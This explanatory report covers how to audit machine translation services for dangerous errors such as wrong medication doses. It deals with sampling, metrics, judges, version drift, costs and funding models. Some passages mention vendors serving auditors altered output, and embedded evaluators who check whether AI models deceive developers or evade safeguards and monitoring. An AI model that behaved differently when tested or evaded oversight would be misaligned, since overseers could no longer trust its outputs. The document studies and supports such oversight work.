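An error rate of 6 percent could mean ten wrong doses a month or ten thousand, depending on how many such instructions people translate into Somali. Google's monthly word count doesn't show how many words concern medicine or which languages they are in, though the vendor's logs might. A hospital with its own logs could at least count the faulty instructions it gave to patients. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes this as grey-box access, which is typical of an organisation that uses another company's model. An outside investigator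 would need the cooperation of whoever holds the records. Even complete logs wouldn't show whether a parent gave the child 25 mL.

The vendor doesn't have a full view either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see failures that don't occur in controlled tests. A Somali-speaking nurse might notice a mistranslated dose before anyone at the company does.

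An auditor can't tell from translations alone whether the vendor already knew about the fault, though complaints, internal test results and emails could show this. An outsider can create some evidence by reporting the error and keeping a dated copy of the report. If the auditor sends the vendor ten examples in March and the service still produces 25 mL in September, the vendor has had six months' notice. If the error has disappeared, the vendor may have fixed it because of the report, or an unrelated update may have removed it.

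### Could a vendor treat test traffic differently?

All these inferences assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A vendor could recognise a test by its published sentences, by an account in a university's name or by a burst of similar queries, and route it to a better model. There appears to be no published evidence that a translation vendor has done this.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor can't detect such a substitution through a single channel controlled by the company if the altered answers pass the test. They consider special interfaces for auditors, where the company knows that every query is part of an audit. More queries through the same channel don't help, because the company can keep its altered answers consistent. The auditor needs to compare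 those answers with a second source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the interface that ordinary users see. The probe in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task had no second source, which helps explain why it needed the model's internals.

Two honest sources can also disagree, so the auditor must estimate how often this happens without relying on the company's own figures. Suppose 5.8 percent of comparisons would produce a mismatch even with an honest company. If a dishonest company altered 10 percent of its answers, the expected mismatch rate would be

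0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058 = 0.146

The first part covers altered answers that the comparison catches, and the second covers unaltered answers that mismatch anyway. In 127 comparisons, the auditor would expect about 7 mismatches from the honest company and 19 from the dishonest one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset, inferring gender from people's names with 94.2 percent accuracy. With 127 comparisons in 750 queries, they had a 70 percent chance of detecting the manipulation.

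For translation, volunteers could paste some of the test sentences into the website or app on their own devices, and the auditor could compare the results with the API's. But vendors openly use different models for their websites and APIs, so a mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The auditor would learn more by using the same product throughout and changing only what might identify the test, for example by sending the same sentences from a known research account and from ordinary users' accounts. If the research account consistently got better translations, the auditor would have reason for suspicion but not proof, since vendors also give new models to some users before others.

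## How is a sound audit of a translation service designed?

An auditor makes most of the important decisions before translating anything. The steps are to state a claim, choose languages and texts, choose whether to test the website, app or API, collect the translations, have them judged, analyse the judgments, let the vendor reply, and publish. Suppose a patients' charity wants to know which of three services, if any, is safe enough for hospital discharge instructions in ten languages.

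### What is the claim?

An audit could test the claim that the service's free website makes a critical error in no more than 2 percent of sentences when it translates English discharge instructions into Vietnamese. "Is this service good at Vietnamese?" is too vague to test. The charity also has to define a critical error, with examples. The definition would include a wrong dose and exclude clumsy word order, but someone has to decide whether it includes a missing appointment date.

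The usual mistake is to choose the claim after seeing the results. An auditor who compares two equally good services on doses, dates, negation, gender and politeness in ten languages runs 50 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold can expect two or three to show a difference by chance. Exploring the data is a good way to find suspected faults, but the auditor then needs to test new sentences to confirm them. Publishing a dated plan in advance lets readers see which claims were made before the results were known.

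### Which texts, and in which languages?

When choosing test texts, auditors most often go wrong by using whatever is at hand, such as news articles or an old public test set. People may not use the service for such texts, and the model may have been trained on them. For the 2025 WMT competition, Kocmi and colleagues collected recent texts, including news from February 2025, and used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated prose can distort the results. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere tested its translation model on WMT texts released after it had finished building the model. An outsider usually doesn't know when a vendor finished training, so new texts are safest.

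Selecting difficult texts saves time when the aim is to rank systems, but it can't produce an everyday error rate. The WMT organisers, for example, picked hard documents and then had people judge the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. For an everyday error rate, the charity needs a random sample of the instructions that hospitals hand out, typing errors included. It can add a challenge set about doses and report those results separately.

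An audit may need to specify the dialect and alphabet as well as the language. In the WMT results for Egyptian Arabic, the anonymous commercial service ONLINE-B scored 1.7 out of 100, probably because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as many systems did. A patient in Cairo might well understand that. Serbian has two alphabets, and when the organisers asked for the Latin one, ONLINE-B and ONLINE-G wrote about 98 percent of the words in Cyrillic. When the organisers asked for Cyrillic, some judges marked every word in the Latin alphabet as an error, but the scores they gave such texts ranged from 10 to 90. The charity should ask speakers of each language what counts as a failure, and give every judge the same rule.

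### How many sentences are enough?

If a service makes a critical error in a share *p* of sentences, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3 / n

If the charity finds no critical errors in 300 sentences, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a patient who takes home 20 sentences of instructions has an 18 percent chance of receiving at least one critical error.

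Comparing two services takes more sentences. The number needed for each service is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to 80 percent *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that does. For rates of 2 and 5 percent, the formula gives about 585 sentences per language. With ten languages and three services, that makes 17,550 judgments before anyone gives a second opinion.

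The formula assumes that each service translates different sentences. If all three translate the same ones, the charity may need fewer, because it can compare the services sentence by sentence. In the best case, where the worse service fails on every sentence that the better one gets wrong, about 260 would be enough. If the services' failures are unrelated, the charity needs as many sentences as the formula gives. It can't know in advance how much the failures will overlap.

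Both calculations also assume that an error in one sentence doesn't make an error in another more likely. Sentences made from templates break this assumption. The charity could write 20 templates, such as "Take [number] tablets every [number] hours", and fill each in 15 ways to get 300 sentences. If the service misreads "every", all 15 sentences from that template may fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

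D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of sentences per template, and *r* is the correlation between errors in sentences from the same template. With 15 sentences per template and a correlation of 0.2, D is 3.8, so the 300 sentences provide only as much information as 79 independent ones. Even if the audit found no errors, a true error rate of almost 4 percent would still be plausible. Comparing services would require about 2,220 sentences per language for each service, or nearly 67,000 judgments in all.

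Writing more templates and filling each one only twice greatly reduces the number of sentences needed. If the correlation stays the same, D falls to 1.2 and 702 sentences are enough. Sentences taken from one document are also correlated, because they share vocabulary and an author.

### Website, app or API?

The auditor should access the service the same way as the people the claim is about. The usual mistake is to test the API because it is convenient and then publish the result under the product's name. If the sample is too large to paste into the website by hand, the auditor could run all of it through the API, run 100 of the sentences through the website as well, and report how often the translations differ.

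Settings can also change the result. In *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext*, Flückiger, Amrhein and colleagues (2025) pasted whole texts into the two companies' free websites. They chose a specific regional variety of a language wherever a service offered one and otherwise kept the default settings, for example leaving the level of politeness unset. Supertext offered Swiss varieties of German, French and Italian, but DeepL offered no regional varieties of these languages, so the requests to the two services differed slightly.

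The auditor should name the source language in the request, or test automatic language detection separately if users normally rely on it. If a service mistakes Portuguese for Spanish, it may translate badly even if its Portuguese is good. *English Please* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) tested DeepL, Amazon Translate and five language models on 1,300 software bug reports. Amazon Translate was the best at identifying the source language, with an accuracy of only 47 percent.

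### Why can the same sentence get two translations?

A translation service can itself change over time, which is called version drift. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) used translations of 1,371 sentences, which researchers had collected weekly from Google Translate between May 2018 and March 2024. The output barely changed from one week to the next. But for each language pair, 56 to 63 of about 70 monthly snapshots had distinct scores, so the service changed in most months.

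*You've Changed* (2025) warns that a language model can change while researchers are collecting its output. An auditor who collects Spanish translations in March and Somali ones in June may therefore be comparing two versions of a service as well as two languages. This is probably the most common mistake in collecting outputs. The charity should collect everything within a few days, mix the languages and services in random order, and send the same 20 or so sentences at the start, middle and end to check whether a service has changed.

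Language models also vary on purpose. Many choose each next word at random, in proportion to its probability, after a setting called *temperature* (*T*) has sharpened or flattened the probabilities:

P(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Here pᵢ is the model's original probability for word *i*. Suppose a model gives *el doctor* a probability of 75 percent and *la doctora* 25 percent. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities stay the same, and at 0.5 they become 90 and 10 percent. Near zero, the model writes *el doctor* almost every time. At 0.5, an auditor who sends the sentence only once will probably see *el doctor* and miss that the model also produces *la doctora*.

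Even with the temperature near zero, the same request can produce different translations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider processes many customers' requests together, and that the other requests in the batch slightly alter the calculations. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny alteration can change the translation.

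The charity should therefore send some of its sentences several times and report how often the judgment changes. Repeats measure randomness but don't enlarge the sample, so 300 sentences sent five times still count as a sample of 300.

### Can an outsider tell whether the model has changed?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test of whether two endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests for a particular model, serve the same model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both endpoints several times and measures how much the answers differ. If the models are the same, answers from different endpoints should differ no more, on average, than answers from one endpoint. A program then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

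The test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as model compression when it used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

DeepL and Google don't publish their translation models, so an auditor can't compare a service's output with that of a reference copy. But the auditor can compare translations from the service's website with those from its API, or translations from March with those from September. If a service always translates the same text the same way, any new wording shows that something has changed, so no statistical test is needed.

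Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 language-model endpoints for over four months by sending each one the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows whether all 37 were real. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace supplied the necessary probabilities.

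For services that return only text, it is useful to look for inputs where two words are almost equally likely to come next, since even a slight change to the model can change which one it outputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes this method but uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, which avoids a new search for each. The charity could likewise use its repeated sentences as a fixed set.

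These tests can miss changes and raise false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test by Gao and colleagues had less than a 20 percent chance of detecting compression in smaller models. Two genuine copies of the same model could also look different because they ran on different software. A detected change may have made the translations better, worse or just different, so the auditor still has to judge the new output.

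### Who or what should judge the translations?

Automatic metrics are the only practical choice for very large samples. Patil and colleagues scored seven systems' translations of the 1,300 fault reports with five metrics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came first on all five. On one metric, COMET, GPT-4o scored 0.364 and Google's Gemini scored 0.360. No human judged the systems' translations, so it is unclear whether a programmer would notice the difference or whether either system made errors that mattered.

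Different metrics can also rate the same translation very differently. Kocmi and colleagues used each of their metrics to rank the systems' translations of every paragraph and divided each ranking into tenths. In 24 percent of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart.

A developer can also train a system to score well on a metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on scores from metrics similar to those the WMT organisers used, and its rank fell when people judged it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that automatic rankings might favour systems that use metrics to choose among several candidate translations.

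Comparing metric scores across languages is even riskier. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that the scores were biased between languages. The difference between a score of 80 in Spanish and 70 in Somali may therefore be larger or smaller than the real difference in quality.

Large language models can also score translations. Cohere used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do this without a reference translation, partly because its own tests suggested that older metrics no longer matched human judgment well. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) found that large language models were good at ranking whole systems, but that standard metrics with a reference translation did better on individual passages. The charity needs to find individual dangerous sentences, so it isn't enough for a model's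 overall rankings to match people's closely. The charity could use a language model, preferably from a company whose translator isn't in the test, to flag suspicious sentences for people to check. People would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged sentences to estimate how many errors the model missed.

Professional annotators provide the most useful evidence. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave each error a weight of 0 if it was neutral, 1 if minor, 5 if major and 25 if critical. They then calculated

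quality score = 100 − 100 × (total weight / words in the source)

One 147-word text had 21 errors with a total weight of 41, so it scored 72.1. A single critical error in that text would lower the score by 17 points, as much as 25 minor errors would. The choice of weights can therefore determine which service ranks first. An audit about safety should report the number of critical errors separately, because a service can make them and still have a good average.

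The usual mistake with human judges is to employ one per language and treat that person's opinion as fact. In the WMT evaluation, the correlation between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai. The Maasai judges gave the professional translation 9.6 points out of 100 and the best machine translation 9.8. With so little agreement and such low scores, that ranking is almost no evidence that the machine translation was better.

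A clean result is also weaker evidence if judges miss errors. If they overlook one critical error in five, and find none in 300 sentences, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.25 percent, rather than 1 percent. To save money, the charity could ask a second judge to check every sentence the first one flagged, plus a random tenth of the others.

Showing judges several translations at once saves time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each passage. Seeing three translations side by side cut their time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two judges' scores from 20 points to 17. At these speeds, 17,550 judgments would take about 260 hours instead of 380, though single sentences should go faster than the study's passages of up to 120 words.

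The judges also marked fewer errors per passage, 1.5 on average instead of 1.9. That matters little for a ranking but could matter a lot for a count of dangerous errors. The charity should try both layouts on a few translations with known errors before choosing one.

### Can an auditor find errors without a reference translation?

*Metamorphic testing* checks whether a system behaves consistently when the input changes in a controlled way. The tester specifies in advance how the outputs should relate to each other, so nobody has to supply a correct answer for each input (*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, 2026).

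For the charity, one rule might be that changing "Take 2 tablets on Tuesday" to "Take 3 tablets on Tuesday" should change only the number in the translation and any words that must agree with it. Another might be that adding "not" must change the translation. A program can apply such rules to thousands of sentence pairs and send the violations to a bilingual judge. The method suits smaller languages because their few bilingual judges don't have to read every translation.

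The method can't detect an error that the service makes consistently. If the service always translates "micro" as "milli", every pair will pass. The method also raises false alarms, because a good translator may rephrase a sentence when one word changes. The share of pairs that break a rule therefore doesn't measure the service's error rate.

Software engineers have used this approach to test machine translation for years. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites about ten such studies, including one of Google Translate and one of DeepL.

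### Can the choice of method change the winner?

The comparison of DeepL and Supertext is an example of sound design. Its eight authors and the eight professional translators who judged the output all worked for Supertext, a Swiss translation company. The texts were help pages and business articles from the *New York Times* and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. The judges saw both translations of each text in full, without knowing which service had produced which, and chose the better version of each segment (usually a sentence) or rated the two versions equal.

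DeepL beat Supertext from English into Swiss German, winning 88 segments to 57 and 13 texts to five. In the other three language directions, the services were about even when counted by segment, but Supertext was ahead when counted by text. Its largest lead was from German into Italian, where it won ten texts, lost seven and tied three.

Flückiger and colleagues awarded each text to the service that had won more of its segments; the judges never gave a separate verdict on a whole text. The same judgments can therefore favor different services depending on whether segments or texts are counted. If DeepL wins one text by six segments to one and loses two others by two to one, it leads by eight segments to five but loses by two texts to one.

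Flückiger and colleagues suggest that Supertext was more consistent across long texts. In their example, DeepL translated the German *Startseite* as both "start page" and "home page", while Supertext kept to "homepage". Supertext may have this advantage, but the ten-to-seven count by text is weak evidence for it. If the services were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 63 percent of the time, and the paper reports no significance test. Auditors could get better evidence by asking judges to choose between complete texts and testing whether the result could be due to chance.

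The English-to-Japanese results at WMT changed much more. In the official evaluation, the professional translation was alone in first place. Zouhar and colleagues had other professionals judge part of the same material, and the professional translation ranked fifth of ten when they saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at a time. The selection of texts explains some of the drop from first place, but the difference between fifth and third came from the number of translations shown at once or from chance.

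Minder and colleagues compared metrics with human judgment directly. They used DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation to translate summaries of scientific papers from English into French. Language-technology researchers and a group of translators then corrected the output.

| Question | Automatic metrics | Human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine translation | DeepL | DeepL |
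| Best translation after correction | DeepL | Systran |
| Gain from correction by researchers | 0.8 points | 25.6 points |
| Gain from correction by translators | 0.7 points | 16.2 points |

The metrics and the annotators ranked the three uncorrected systems in the same order, so the metrics would have been enough for someone who only wanted to pick a service. They were much less useful for deciding whether correction was worth paying for. The gains from correction aren't directly comparable, since COMET and the annotators' scale measure different things. The metrics also covered 337 corrected texts, while the annotators examined only 24 machine translations and their corrected versions. With so few texts, Systran's lead over DeepL after correction (89.7 to 84.5) could easily be due to chance.

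### What should the analysis report?

The charity should report each service's error rate in each language with a margin of error. Six critical errors in 300 independent sentences is a rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 4 percent. If the sentences came from templates or shared documents, the margin of error should be calculated with each template or document as a single unit.

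The most common mistake is to treat every difference in rank as a real difference in quality. WMT avoids this by giving systems a range of ranks when the differences between them aren't statistically significant. In the 2025 results for Italian, four systems shared the range one to four.

Comparing each pair of three services in ten languages means 30 comparisons, of which one or two would probably look significant even if all three services were equally good. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 30. To keep 80 percent power, the charity would then need about 1,180 sentences per language for each service, twice as many as before. If it can't afford that, it could name in advance the few comparisons that matter most and describe the rest as exploratory.

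An average error rate across languages would be a poor main result, because it may not match the rate in any of them. A service with error rates of 1 percent in nine languages and 41 percent in the tenth averages 5 percent.

### When should the vendor see the results?

The charity should contact the vendor after collecting the translations and before publishing. Sending the test sentences earlier would let the vendor fix their translations during the audit. But if an error could hurt someone soon, such as a tenfold dose, the charity should save the evidence and then report the error immediately.

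The vendor needs the failed sentences, their translations, the settings and the time of each request. The charity can ask which model produced the translations, whether the vendor can reproduce the errors and whether it disputes any judgments. A fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days, prevents the vendor from blocking the audit by delaying its reply.

Once the vendor has fixed the problem, the charity should run a second test that includes new sentences and publish both results. Replacing the original error rate is a common mistake, because that rate still describes what users received on the test date.

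### What do others need to repeat the audit?

Auditors most often let readers down by publishing scores without the translations. The old version of a service may disappear within weeks, and the saved output is then the only thing that anyone can judge again. Flückiger and colleagues released their source texts, both sets of translations and every rating, which is why outsiders can recalculate their results. Where a contract or patient privacy limits what an auditor can publish, the report should list what is missing. A full record would include:

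- the claim, the definition of each type of error and the sample-size calculation, with the date on which the auditor fixed them;
- the source texts, with their original punctuation and line breaks, and how the auditor chose them;
- the product, the route, the type of account, the country and the version of any app;
- the model's name, if the service gives one, and every setting, including those left at the default;
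- for a language model, the complete instruction and the temperature;
- the time and order of every request, the number of repeats, and any refusals or failures;
- the raw output, before anyone tidied it;
- the judges' qualifications and instructions, their individual judgments and how well they agreed;
- the code for the analysis, and all the comparisons made, including those that found no difference;
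- the vendor's reply and the results of any later test.

With this record, someone could send the same texts to the service a year later. They should mix the old and new translations and have one panel judge them all without knowing the dates. If new judges score only the new translations, the scores could rise because those judges are more lenient, even if the service hasn't improved.

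## What would a wider programme of independent auditing need?

The patients' charity could run its audit once, on a single grant. Keeping the results current means repeating the test every few months with judges who apply the same standards each time. That takes an organisation with steady funding, its own test texts and fixed rules for dealing with vendors. For ten languages, such a programme might cost about $112,000 a year, nearly all of it for people's time. Deciding who should run it is harder, because the auditors with the most access inside AI companies have had to accept limits on what they publish.

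### What would the programme consist of?

The programme would need funding that vendors don't control, because a company that pays for its own audit can decline to renew it after a bad result. Research grants avoid this problem, but they usually last a few years and go to new questions rather than repeated tests. Hospitals and public bodies that use machine translation could pay a yearly fee instead. Vendors could also pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, provided they have no say in how the programme spends the money. A levy of 0.01 percent on 2025's estimated $1.4 billion in direct sales would raise $140,000.

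A standing pool of paid bilingual judges would make the results more consistent. Taira and colleagues relied on volunteers and had only two for Armenian. With a permanent pool, the programme could train judges and measure how strict each one is. It could also mix old translations with new ones to check whether a judge's standards have changed.

The programme could keep half of its test sentences each round and replace the other half. That would allow comparisons over time and still catch a vendor that had fixed only the old sentences. Because some vendors store what customers send, the programme would also need a reserve of unused sentences. It could publish sentences after retiring them.

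Full tests twice a year would miss some changes, since a service can change in most months. A programme could also send the same 20 sentences to each service every week and alert the auditors when the translations change. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar combination for the most advanced AI systems: periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A translation programme could mark an error rate as out of date as soon as the weekly test revealed a new model.

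Every vendor should get the same advance notice of its results, for example 30 days, under a published rule. Otherwise a large company could negotiate for more time than a small one.

A public register of failures would let nurses, translators and other users report errors between tests. Each entry would give the source text, the translation, the service, the date and the vendor's response. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, already includes Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". Auditors couldn't calculate an error rate from such reports, but they could use them to decide what to test next and to show when a vendor received a warning.

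Vendors could also offer research accounts that give access to each version of a model for a year after its replacement. Auditors could then run new sentences through the old and new models on the same day. The terms of these accounts could include a safe harbour against lawsuits and suspensions. Auditors would still have to test the ordinary product, since its users don't receive the archived version.

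### Could a consumer organisation run it?

Consumer organisations already test products in this way. Consumer Reports in the United States and Stiftung Warentest in Germany buy the products they test, accept no advertising and earn much of their income from readers. The German government founded Stiftung Warentest in 1964 and has supported it with public money. The foundation sends manufacturers its measurements before publication so they can point out mistakes. It also earns licence fees from companies that use its verdicts in advertising, so even this model takes some money from vendors.

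Both organisations have had to defend their tests in court. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander about the room. Bose sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in 1984 because the evidence didn't show that it had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that product testers have wide discretion if they are neutral, competent and try to be accurate. A translation programme that publishes its methods and raw results would have a good defence under either standard. But the Bose dispute took 14 years, so the programme would need money for lawyers even if it expected to win.

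It is unclear how often consumer organisations have tested translation apps, or whether they used bilingual judges. They already buy products anonymously for testing, and could easily do the same with translation services by having ordinary customers open the test accounts. They also share the cost of some tests across countries through a network called International Consumer Research & Testing, and a network like this could help find judges for many languages.

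Auditors would need to grade each language separately instead of giving the usual overall grade, because a service that translates Spanish very well can still make dangerous errors in Somali. A magazine that depends on subscribers has a reason to test what most of them use, so it might never test Somali translations of hospital discharge instructions. A consumer organisation could run the programme well if hospitals or a public fund paid for testing the languages that subscribers wouldn't pay for.

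### What would a year cost?

Suppose the programme tests three services in ten languages twice a year, using 585 sentences per language each time. That many sentences is about enough to tell a critical-error rate of 2 percent from one of 5 percent. APIs for dedicated translation models have typically cost between $10 and $25 per million characters, and the estimate below uses the higher price. It assumes that a sentence has 100 characters, that judges, writers and testers cost $50 an hour, and that each judgment takes a minute. Professional translators in the Japanese study by Zouhar and colleagues needed roughly that long for a longer passage.

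| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| API translations | 6.6 million characters, including the weekly checks | $170 |
| Website checks | 6,000 translations pasted by hand, half a minute each | $2,500 |
| First judgments | 35,100 translations | $29,250 |
| Second judgments | 8,250 translations | $6,900 |
| Training for judges | 20 people, eight hours each | $8,000 |
| New test sentences | 585 sentences, ten minutes each | $4,900 |
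| Coordinator | Half-time, including overheads | $50,000 |
| Legal advice and publication | A rough allowance | $10,000 |
| Total | | about $112,000 |

The number of second judgments is based on the assumption that the first judge flags 15 percent of the translations and a second judge checks all of those and a tenth of the rest.

API fees make up less than 0.2 percent of the programme's total cost. Even if the programme sent every test sentence five times to measure randomness, API fees would stay below $600. Checking a small sample by hand on the websites costs far more than translating everything through the API.

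The coordinator is the largest cost in this budget, but judging costs about $4,400 per language and would exceed it at 12 languages. If each judgment took two minutes instead of one, the total would rise to about $148,000. Judges for rare languages may also charge more than $50 an hour.

Twenty hospitals could fund the whole programme for about $5,600 each. That is a small sum for a hospital, which suggests the main obstacle is organising the buyers. Each hospital would benefit from published results whether or not it had paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

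### Who should do the testing?

Independent teams could test services from outside, an official body could accredit auditors and give them more access, or companies could let evaluators work inside their offices. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar range. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have less access but more independence.

| Model | Independence | Depth | Coverage |
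|---|---|---|---|
| Many outside teams with black-box access | High, if vendors don't fund them | Inputs and outputs only | Potentially wide |
| Accredited auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can include logs, documents and model internals | The companies that the scheme covers |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Limited, because the company grants the access | Potentially the greatest, within the agreed scope | A few companies and questions |

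The outside teams could cover many languages, but they may not, because nobody assigns them any. Urman and colleagues found a focus on English and Western countries, which unequal access can't explain because people anywhere can use the kinds of system they reviewed. Giving researchers more freedom would probably produce more tests of gender in Spanish, so a programme has to commission tests in Somali if it needs them.

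Accreditation would give hospitals a reason to trust an auditor they don't know. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, examines how audits work in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account, and that much depends on who selects the auditors, what they can see and what happens after they report. Its proposals include a board to oversee auditors and a national system for reporting incidents.

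Brundage and colleagues make a similar proposal for the developers of the most advanced AI. They want tiered certificates for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and have a waiting period before moving to or from a company they might audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

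They also define four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can trust a finding. The first level is the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. A translation auditing programme could label its results similarly, for example to distinguish an API test from one that also used the vendor's logs.

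The proposal would cover translation only in part. One of its four risk categories is unintended behaviour that harms users, which could include a wrong dose in a translation. But the proposal covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so it might include Google's Gemini and exclude a model built only for translation. A black-box test wouldn't qualify as a "frontier AI audit", because the definition requires access to non-public information.

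Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. This recommendation would be easier to apply to translation. A public hospital could refuse to buy a translation service unless the vendor allowed independent tests and the publication of the results.

### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories and assigned some of them to a different system. The researchers allocated auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had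 other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also rewarded auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the central fund alone mattered. A translation programme could adopt all the changes together by assigning judges at random, paying them from a common fund and having others check a sample of their work.

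The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### What terms do embedded evaluators accept?

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with some of the access its employees have. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 concern severe risks, such as models that deceive their developers or evade safeguards. Although they don't cover translation, they show what outsiders may have to accept in exchange for deep access.

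On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not holding shares in the company. Its other evaluators receive less access and narrower rights to publish.

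METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

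METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers can see the estimate and know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the resulting pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

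Apollo is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and expects to test the company's monitoring systems. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the pilot as a whole but said it didn't meet Altman's promise.

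The table compares the three agreements with the most published detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
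| Company's power over publication | No veto, but it can require some redactions | It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | It can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

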